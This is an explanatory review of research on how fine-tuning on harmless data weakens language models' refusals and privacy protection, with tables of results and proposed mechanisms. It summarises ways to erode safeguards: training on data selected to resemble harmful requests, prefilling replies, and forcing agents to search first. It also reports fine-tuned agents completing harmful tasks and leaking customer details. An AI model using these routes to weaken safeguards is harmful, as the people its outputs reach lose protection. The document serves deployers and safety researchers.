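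new average = (1 − λ) h + λ p

Training adjusts the vectors, which changes λ and p, until the model's output fits the task. The equation allows a direct comparison with the original model only in the first layer, because the prefix alters the inputs to every later layer. Removing the prefix restores the original model exactly.

Freezing the model's weights while training a prefix may not preserve safety behaviour. If the task data contains no harmful requests, the training objective doesn't penalise the loss of refusals.

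There is very little direct evidence on how much this matters. The main comparison is in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which adapted Llama-2-7B-Chat in several ways. Prefix tuning, a close relative of prompt tuning, adds learned vectors at every layer. LoRA trains small matrices that it adds to the weights, and LLaMA-Adapter trains a small add-on to a frozen model. The paper used two datasets, one with 100 harmful examples and one that gave the model a new, obedient identity.

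| Method | Highly harmful responses after harmful examples | Average harmfulness after identity data (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3% | 1.02 |
| Training all weights | 80.0% | 4.27 |
| LoRA | 80.6% | 4.04 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 67.6% | 1.90 |
| Learned prefix | 42.4% | 1.32 |

The prefix weakened safety the least with both datasets, but a rise from 0.3% to 42.4% is still very large. Its smaller effect may mean that the prefix learned less from the data, in which case it might also be worse at a legitimate task. Both datasets were meant to weaken the model's safety, so the results are little guide to a prefix that a hotel chain trains on ordinary booking conversations. The chain would have to test the model on harmful requests with its own prefix attached.

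## How much safety behaviour is lost when a model is fine-tuned on harmless data?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the developer's safety results come from a different model from the one the deployer uses. Researchers measure the change in safety behaviour by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was the first widely cited paper to measure the loss of safety behaviour after training on harmless data. A team from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over ordinary public datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies'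 policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

After Llama-2 was fine-tuned on Alpaca, 53 of its 330 responses were fully harmful, up from one. More than four-fifths were still not fully harmful, so ordinary training weakened the model's safety a great deal without removing it. The loss was also uneven, with safety consistently weaker on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on the other categories, whichever dataset the team used.

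For Llama-2, the team used the officially recommended settings. Smaller batches and a higher learning rate (larger weight updates) generally caused a greater loss of safety behaviour. More passes over the data did not always have this effect, probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. The rates in the table therefore reflect one training recipe, and both models are now old. Later studies also found that harmless fine-tuning can change safety behaviour a lot, but their results differ in the size of the change and sometimes in its direction.

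### Medical and legal models in wide use

Llama-2 trained on Alpaca in a laboratory may not resemble the models that deployers build. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes. They also compared open models with versions adapted under controlled conditions. The changes in measured safety were large, but models frequently improved on some tests and got worse on others, in both general and domain-specific safety tests.

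This makes it hard for a deployer to rely on a single benchmark. A legal assistant could become better at refusing to write malware but worse at refusing to help someone hide assets from a court, and a deployer who tested only the malware requests would report an improvement. Some of the disagreement may also come from the tests and their automated judges.

Even within medicine, fine-tuning makes some models safer and others less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs, and the result for MedGemma depended on the model's size. Overall, medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit.

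### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Public models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which part of the training caused a change. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock and colleagues at Cambridge kept the tasks the same and varied the training method. They trained four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems or programming tasks. One version learned from worked answers by supervised fine-tuning, and another learned by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

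The team then scored each model on 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, flattery of the user, stereotyping and willingness to accept shutdown. With four models, that makes 60 scores for each method.

| Result | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, ignoring direction | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Scores that shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Scores equal to the original within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
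| Scores too uncertain to classify | 10 | 10 |

After supervised fine-tuning, 28 scores improved, 30 got worse and two stayed the same. The changes ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18. A deployer has to care about the particular behaviours that got worse, because a better stereotyping score doesn't make up for a loss of refusals. Averaging the changes with their signs would hide these losses and make fine-tuning look almost harmless. Scores for safety, factuality and the group of tests that includes shutdown and power-seeking tended to change the most.

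The figure of 4.96 points may understate the changes. Each score averages the results for the mathematics and programming versions of a model, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. When the team looked at the finer parts of each test, the average change was 8.76 points.

Reinforcement learning changed safety behaviour less. The three clear changes were all in Llama 3.1 8B, which became better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and avoiding stereotypes, but much more likely to make up facts.

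Elcock and colleagues also tried to make supervised fine-tuning gentler by adding a penalty for moving away from the original model:

loss = (ordinary fine-tuning loss) + β × KL( new model ‖ original model )

RLHF uses a similar penalty, and β again sets its strength. The team tested it on two of the four models and counted 112 finer-grained scores, so the starting figure differs slightly from the one above.

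| β | Average change | Scores that shifted, of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 4.68 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 |

The strongest penalty roughly halved the drift, while the weakest made little difference. Because the penalty discourages any change, it also undid some of the improvements. A deployer who wants the new model to be safer than the old one would need a different method.

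Stopping training early looks less promising, because much of the drift had often appeared by the time a model learned its task. For example, when Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics, its instruction-following score had already fallen 7.4 points by the first checkpoint, out of an eventual drop of 11.8.

### A model trained on booking conversations

Choudhari and Singh's *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* studies the case closest to the hotel chain's assistant. They trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support, using one version of the data that included customers' personal details and another with them removed. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse.

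Before fine-tuning, the models strongly refused 42.6% of the requests on average. Afterwards they strongly refused fewer than 10%, and they gave harmful answers to many of the requests they had previously refused. The loss was greatest in models trained on data containing personal details. More than a tenth of those models' responses were harmful and also leaked personal information.

The models' behaviour also changed on questions unrelated to harm. When Choudhari and Singh asked philosophical questions, the fine-tuned models often returned to the subject of bookings, and those trained on personal details sometimes included customers' identifiers in their answers. Swapping the speakers' roles in the training data reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals.

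These models were small, and they strongly refused fewer than half of the requests even before fine-tuning. A larger model with firmer refusals might lose less of its safety behaviour. Still, a modest hotel business could collect 5,000 support messages, and the task itself was harmless. On this evidence, removing personal details before training seems worth doing, though it would not be enough.

A test made up of harmful requests can also miss a loss of privacy protection, the failure that matters most to a hotel. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning severely weakened contextual privacy, which is a model's ability to judge what information it may share with whom in a given situation. The affected models still did well on standard safety and capability tests. One cause was training a model to be proactively helpful. Another model, fine-tuned on emotional support conversations,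 stopped respecting people's boundaries in unrelated situations.

A hotel's fine-tuned model could refuse every request for malware or weapons and still fail to protect a guest by giving his room number to a caller who claims to be his wife.

### Fine-tuning in other languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language of harmless fine-tuning data affects safety. They generated 1,000 everyday prompts and responses in English, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with 4 billion parameters or fewer. They evaluated 357 models in total, including repeated runs and the original models.

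The test was SORRY-Bench again, this time scored by how often a model complied. Native speakers checked and corrected the translated requests. These are the results for the smallest model in each family:

| Model | Fine-tuned in | English requests, before → after | Same-language requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
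| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The same content more than doubled Gemma's compliance with harmful requests in English and reduced Qwen's. The reduction probably doesn't mean Qwen became safer, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests after training. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that this very small model was breaking down.

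The largest relative increase came from a bigger model, Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after being fine-tuned in that language. Fine-tuning it in English had almost no effect on how often it complied with harmful requests in English, and fine-tuning it in other languages generally made it comply with fewer of them. A Brazilian company that fine-tuned the model in Portuguese and ran only the usual English benchmark could have concluded that it had become safer.

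Part of the increase in harmful compliance in other languages may reflect better comprehension. Models usually started with lower compliance in those languages than in English, and a model that has learned more Portuguese can answer more Portuguese requests of every kind. But general ability did not change consistently with harmful compliance across the six models, so better comprehension can't be the whole explanation.

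The training settings were also fairly aggressive. With a gentler version of the same method, English fine-tuning raised the smallest Gemma's compliance from 30.2% to 44.1%, instead of to 65.5%. That increase is still large, but it is about three-fifths smaller than the original one.

### Speech models and the choice of data

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) reports the most extreme result in this literature. Kimi-Audio, a model that takes spoken input, complied with 4.6% of harmful spoken requests before fine-tuning and 87.1% afterwards, although every training example was harmless.

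To get this result, the researchers chose the training examples. They measured how close each harmless question was in meaning to a set of harmful requests, and trained on the closest 25%. With randomly chosen questions from the same dataset, the changes were far smaller and less regular:

| Model | Before | Random 25% | Random 50% | Random 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% |
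| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% |

Kimi-Audio became slightly safer when fine-tuned on half of the data and much less safe when fine-tuned on three-quarters of it. A deployer who fine-tuned on one random sample could have seen either result.

The 87.1% also depends on the test. On a second set of harmful requests, the same fine-tuned model's rate rose from 14.2% to 26.3%, a substantial but much smaller increase. The measure of closeness that did the most damage also differed between models. For Qwen2.5-Omni, how the recordings sounded mattered most, ahead of what the speakers said.

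Most deployers would never select their data this way on purpose, but some might do it by accident because certain legitimate subjects are similar to harmful ones. A pharmacy's questions about overdoses or a bank's questions about fraud would probably resemble harmful requests more than a hotel's questions about breakfast would.

### Agents for the web, code and search

Loss of safety behaviour is harder to measure in agents, because fine-tuning can make them better at carrying out harmful tasks as well as more likely to attempt them. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless examples of web navigation or of writing and running code, then recorded how many harmful tasks each agent completed and how many it refused.

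| Model | Type of agent | Harmful tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | Web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | Code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
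| GPT-4o mini | Code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every agent completed more harmful tasks after training. For Llama's web agent, much of the increase came from refusing less often. But Qwen's web agent refused more often after training and still completed four times as many harmful tasks. It had hardly refused any before, so it must have failed most of them at first because it lacked the skill to complete them. All the web percentages are multiples of 1/63, which suggests a test of 63 tasks. That would mean Qwen's refusals rose from two tasks to eight.

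An agent that does more harm because it has become more skilled is more dangerous in practice, but it may be as disposed to refuse as before. Restoring the old refusals would help Llama's web agent but do almost nothing for Qwen's.

Reinforcement learning has damaged alignment less in mathematics and programming, but its effect on search agents is more complicated. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia or the web, with rewards for correct answers. The models still refused ordinary harmful requests as well as before, with refusal scores of about 92 out of 100 for Qwen and 97 for Llama. The Qwen model typically declined and then searched for something harmless. For example, when asked how to launder money, it searched for the legal consequences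 of money laundering.

The difference appeared when the model had to search before it could refuse, which Yang and colleagues arranged by, for example, telling it to begin its response with "I need to search for more information". The trained models then ran several harmful searches in a row, each on a different step of the crime, while the original models more often searched for something safe. The safety of the searches was as much as 69.6% lower in the trained models than in the originals. Refusals and final answers also got worse, but by less.

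Someone has to add that instruction, so this result doesn't measure how the agent responds to ordinary users. But a deployer could unintentionally create the same order of events by building an application that always searches first. Even without the instruction, the trained Llama model ran harmful searches in a substantial share of cases, though a test that scored only refusals would have found no change.

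### How much safety survived in Plaut's experiment

Most of this work starts with a model that behaves well and tests whether fine-tuning makes it less safe. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) expected to find the same loss of safety in agents but did not. The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools, in which most requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. One task is to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug, but the request doesn't give the new dose. An unmodified Qwen model guessed a dose and changed the record. After safety training, it asked what the dose should be.

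All of the open models that Plaut tried scored poorly on safety at the start, mostly because they acted at the first opportunity. There was little good behaviour to lose, so Plaut first trained four of them to be safer and then trained them again to be more helpful. Both stages used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one response over another without a separate reward model. The share of safety that survived was

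(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

A value of 1 means that the second stage preserved all the gains from the first, and 0 means that it erased them. The average was 0.84, and the lowest for any model was 0.64. When the order was reversed, safety training erased nearly all of the earlier gains in helpfulness.

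This result is evidence against the idea that any further training destroys safety. It is less reassuring for deployers than it first appears, because the second stage used the same kind of tasks as the first, whereas a hotel's booking conversations, for example, don't resemble the developer's alignment data in this way. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. The experiment covered one benchmark and four models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

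The models' scores before fine-tuning suggest that their developers' safety training did little for agents facing ambiguous requests. For such tasks, fine-tuning may matter less than the failure of the original alignment to extend to them.

Plaut's result fits with the other cases in which safety held up. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers and supervised fine-tuning with a strong KL penalty both caused less drift than plain supervised fine-tuning. The search agents also kept their ordinary refusals. So the training method seems to matter a good deal, and the large losses in the 2023 experiments are a poor guide to what every method will do.

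### The measurements side by side

| Model | Harmless data | Method | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca instructions | Supervised | Most harmful responses | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca instructions | Supervised | Most harmful responses | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Four models, 1.7–8B | Mathematics and code | Supervised | Average change on 15 aspects of alignment | – | 4.96 points, either way |
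| Four models, 1.7–8B | Mathematics and code | Reinforcement learning | Average change on 15 aspects of alignment | – | 1.53 points, either way |
| Chat models up to 8B | Booking support | Fine-tuning | Strong refusals | 42.6% | Under 10% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Everyday prompts in Portuguese | Supervised, LoRA | Compliance in Portuguese | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Everyday prompts in Hindi | Supervised, LoRA | Compliance in Hindi | 42.3% | 4.8% |
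| Kimi-Audio | Random half of spoken questions | Supervised, LoRA | Spoken harmful requests answered | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Kimi-Audio | Quarter closest to harmful requests | Supervised, LoRA | Spoken harmful requests answered | 4.6% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Web navigation | Supervised | Harmful tasks completed | 23.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Writing and running code | Supervised | Harmful tasks completed | 50.2% | 77.8% |
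| Qwen2.5 | Factual questions with search | Reinforcement learning | Refusal score, ordinary requests | About 92 | About 92 |
| Four models, 7–14B | Tool-use tasks | Preference training | Share of earlier safety gain kept | 100% | 84% |

These rows can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things, and a higher number is good in some and bad in others. Even the definition of "compliance" varies. In the 2023 experiments, a response counted as compliant only if it got the worst possible score, while an agent counted only if it completed a task, which also takes skill.

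The models also started from different rates of harmful responses. Llama-2's rate rose by about 16 percentage points, to more than fifty times its original level, while Gemini's rose by about 28 points, an increase of about half. Gemini therefore lost more safety when measured by additional harmful responses, but Llama-2 lost more relative to how reliable it had been.

The rows also aren't a representative sample of what deployers do. Researchers picked some of these conditions because they expected them to damage safety behaviour, and I can't weight the conditions by how common they are.

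Finally, most of the rows come from tests that contain only harmful requests, and applications differ widely in how often they receive such requests. Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of harmful requests a model complies with from 5% to 30%. If one in 10,000 messages to a hotel's assistant is harmful, the assistant would give 30 harmful responses per million messages, up from 5. For a public chatbot where one message in 100 is harmful, the number would rise from 500 to 3,000.

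## Why does harmless fine-tuning change behaviour it never mentions?

The hotel chain's booking conversations don't reinforce a model's refusals. The same is true of every other ability they don't exercise, yet refusals often weaken far more than the rest. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions. Its harmful-compliance rate rose from 7% to 64%, while its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by less than five points.

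Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this. Most concern refusals, and some fit together as parts of one process. Others concern a different failure, in which the model applies newly learned behaviour where it doesn't belong.

### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they called shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, before any safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because a model learns in pretraining how refusals usually continue. When they started the aligned model's replies with five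 tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful output 42.1% of the time.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can disturb the openings of refusals. Chat models learn to begin ordinary replies with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in a task dataset often begin directly with the answer. The model may therefore give the first token of such an example a low probability. If that probability is p, the loss on the token is −log p, and the slope of the loss with respect to the token's raw score is p − 1. The slope has a size of 0.1 when p is 0.9, but 0.99 when p is 0.01. Early training therefore makes large changes to how the model opens its replies, and Qi and colleagues suggest that these changes also affect the openings of refusals.

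The timing fits this explanation. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to summarise dialogues, its harmful-compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 steps and only to 25.5% after more than 600. Training it to write database queries produced the same pattern. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps prevented most of the damage, and the model learned both tasks just as well. The gradual increase made no difference when the training examples were harmful, so large early steps can explain accidental losses of safety better than deliberate ones.

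In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training is shallow because the base model can already predict much of a refusal once it has begun, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. They prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its next-token probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant that limits how quickly the raw scores change with the weights. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.14C. In the Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token rose, which supports the general idea, but it levelled off nearer 0.5, where the bound is C and implies no reduction. The theorem therefore describes a more extreme case than real refusals. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow alignment to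 gradients that concentrate on early tokens.

Later tests suggest that the first tokens matter but are only part of the problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, left the first five tokens of every response out of the fine-tuning loss. The resulting model was safer than one trained normally, but worse at its task. They also found that some later tokens, including the seventh, moved strongly towards the predictions of an unsafe model.

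The shallowness of alignment also depends on how the model is trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training at positions 20 to 100 of a reply. A model with only shallowly aligned output may still detect harm later in a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), internal signs of harmfulness became clearer as a harmful reply grew longer, provided that researchers read them at the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

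Shallow alignment best explains refusals that begin with a stock phrase. It is less useful for explaining why the booking assistant reveals a room number halfway through an otherwise proper reply.

### Refusal as a direction inside the model

The refusal signal that weakened when models had tools was the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening activity along this direction makes the model refuse, and removing that activity makes it comply.

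Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned three models on a mixture of logical reasoning and general dialogue, and recomputed the refusal direction during training. In all three, it turned steadily away from the original direction, most sharply early in training, and the change was strong in the layers closest to the output. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the activity along the original direction close to its starting value, the models lost less safety. This is decent evidence that the drift contributes to the loss, but it isn't conclusive, since a strong penalty also made the models learn their tasks less well, and so must have restricted more than the refusal signal.

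*RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two possible causes of weakened refusal. Harmful requests may no longer activate the refusal region strongly, or the region itself may have changed. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), the original refusal direction was still useful after medical fine-tuning, although fine-tuning can change the layer where researchers find it. Writing that direction back into the weights of a medical Llama-2 model cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%.

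Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm largely intact but disrupts the step from recognition to refusal. They converted each layer's activity at the position just before the reply's first word into next-token scores. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and higher. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to zero, which would be surprising if the model had to relearn what is harmful.

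They also copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words. That layer's activity almost completely determines the next token, so a high figure would be expected wherever the damage had occurred.

Harmless fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to recognise harm. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* studied guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other systems. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal rate of one of them, Granite Guardian, fell from 85% to 0%, and its internal boundary between harmful and harmless content broke down. All of its outputs became ambiguous, so it could no longer screen content at all. This is a more general failure than answering a request it used to refuse.

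### Why don't task updates miss the safety directions?

If safety depends on only a few directions among a model's billions of weights, an unrelated update should miss those directions almost entirely. A random update in n dimensions has, on average, a fraction d/n of its squared length in any given d-dimensional subspace. For a model with 8 billion weights and 10,000 directions that affect safety, that fraction is one in 800,000.

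Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this reasoning is falsely reassuring, because an update that starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions may not stay perpendicular. Their argument requires that safety depend strongly on a small set of directions, that the first fine-tuning step barely move the model along them, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bend later steps towards them.

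A model with two weights shows how this works. Let a matter only for the task and b only for safety, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be

−a − kab

At the start, the slope with respect to b is −ka = 0, so the first step leaves b alone. But a grows roughly in proportion to training time t, and the push on b is ka, so b grows to about kt²/2. If the safety loss is ½λb², it becomes

λk²t⁴/8

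Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16. In the full theory, λ measures how sharply safety depends on the sensitive directions, and k corresponds to the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Springer and colleagues prove that, under their three conditions, this loss grows at least this fast early in training. A defence that checks only the first gradient would miss this growth.

The proof doesn't establish that real fine-tuning meets the third condition, and the paper didn't measure the curvature term, because doing so for a large model costs too much. The experiments instead computed an overlap score

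Δθᵀ F Δθ

where Δθ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher matrix for safe answers, which measures how quickly the probabilities of those answers change as the weights move. When the researchers trained all the weights, this score mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did less harm. It failed to do so for one dataset, and it didn't work clearly with LoRA, the method that trains small added matrices. So there is evidence that damaging updates end up in sensitive directions, but not that curvature is what takes them there.

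A loss that grows as t⁴ also fits poorly with the timing Qi and colleagues observed, because it starts slowly and they saw nearly 90% of the damage within 10 steps. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the law covers only early training and concerns the probabilities of safe answers, not harmful compliance. But if the first updates already overlap with the sensitive directions, the loss grows as t² even without curvature, and such overlap may be the more common case. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* challenges the idea that a separate safety subspace exists. If safety and ordinary learning share the same directions, task updates would reach them without any special mechanism.

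Springer and colleagues also call the loss unavoidable, which their own results don't quite support. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or mathematics problems.

### Why some harmless examples do more damage

If any update could disturb refusals, the choice of harmless data would hardly matter. It does matter, though, and the experiments of Springer and colleagues include a useful comparison. These are the harmfulness scores after they trained all the weights:

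| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca instructions most like harmful data | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Training on mathematics damaged Qwen more than training on random instructions did, but it damaged Llama less, so whether a subject is safe depends on the model. The Alpaca examples in the fifth row were selected with a method that He, Xia and Henderson published in 2024. It ranks harmless examples by how closely their gradients, the weight changes they would produce in training, match those of harmful examples. These examples damaged Llama far more than random ones from the same dataset.

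One explanation is that a few unusual examples, which resemble harmful data, cause most of the harm. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that ranked lowest for this resemblance. If the explanation were complete, this training should not have affected refusals. Instead, the harmful-compliance rate rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With a second ranking method, the rate for the lowest-ranked examples was 66.7%, and in one version of the model they did more damage than random ones. Resemblance to harmful data therefore worsens the loss of refusals, but ordinary training can cause a large loss without it.

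Similarity between the fine-tuning data and the developer's alignment data may also matter. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues examined this similarity in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites their work as evidence that such similarity can override safety training. A deployer can't easily act on this without access to the alignment data.

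### Unlearning caution

A deployer may want to reduce a model's needless refusals, as a pharmacy would if its assistant refused to discuss overdoses. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can make it less likely to refuse in general. Although the requests and answers are harmless, each example trains the model to switch from refusing to answering, as openly harmful training data also does.

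The change spread to harmful requests only when the model had refused the training requests often enough beforehand and the examples didn't let it learn a narrow exception. Llama 3.1 8B initially refused the requests in two datasets at about the same rate, over 90%. After training on the first, which allowed a narrow exception, it failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests. After training instead on the second, which didn't, it failed to refuse 69%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

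This helps explain why resemblance matters, since harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are probably those a model is most likely to refuse. It doesn't explain why 100 random Alpaca instructions do so much damage, because a chat model would already answer most of them. Wang and colleagues also built their data to produce the effect, and ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage in their experiments. Nobody has shown how often a deployer's own attempt to reduce needless refusals would meet both conditions.

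### Right in one setting, wrong in another

A fine-tuned model can also apply what it learned in contexts where it is inappropriate. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* calls this context confusion. In one experiment, the researchers trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and answers about subjects such as animal breeding, where choosing by sex is normal. They then asked the models about people, for example in hiring. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterwards, depending on the model.

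Training on cases where sharing or keeping data is right, such as research data, had a similar effect on questions about app users' private data, where the rate rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. A third experiment, on physical safety, produced a smaller rise in the Llama models, which had often answered badly before training.

The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning has similar effects on questions that the model represents with similar vectors, even if one is about cattle and the other about job applicants. If a layer multiplies an input vector h by a weight matrix W, changing the weights by ΔW changes the output by hΔW, so similar vectors produce similar changes. The researchers found that the training and test questions had similar vectors and shifted in similar ways.

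They then tested whether this shift could cause the misaligned answers. They computed the average change that fine-tuning had made to the vectors of the training questions, and added it to the vectors of the test questions in the model from before fine-tuning. This made the model give misaligned answers significantly more often than adding a random vector did. They also reduced the similarity between the two kinds of question during training. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings, though the models also fitted their training data a little less closely. These tests give this explanation stronger causal evidence than most of the others have.

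The high rates should be treated with some caution because the researchers wrote each test question as a counterpart to a training example. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The researchers also found a version of the effect in Dolly, an existing public dataset. Training on 391 examples that involved choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid, made answers about groups of people less fair than training on 391 random examples did. These test questions also mirrored the training examples.

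For the hotel chain, the danger would come from training on proper conversations. An assistant that learns to give reservation details to housekeeping might also give them to a caller who sounds like staff. The researchers suspect that context confusion caused the loss of privacy protection described earlier, which followed training for proactive helpfulness. But context confusion doesn't explain why training on everyday instructions makes a model willing to help with weapons or fraud.

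### How emergent misalignment differs

In emergent misalignment, training on narrow, bad data makes a model behave badly in many unrelated ways. The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, described earlier, is an example. The bad medical advice in the table above is also narrow, bad data. It contains no instructions for crimes, but training on it made both models almost as harmful as training on openly harmful examples made Qwen.

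In context confusion, every training example is acceptable in its own context, and the resulting misalignment is narrow. After training on the animal-breeding data, the four models gave misaligned answers to no more than 2% of the standard questions for emergent misalignment, so a deployer who ran only those questions would conclude that nothing was wrong.

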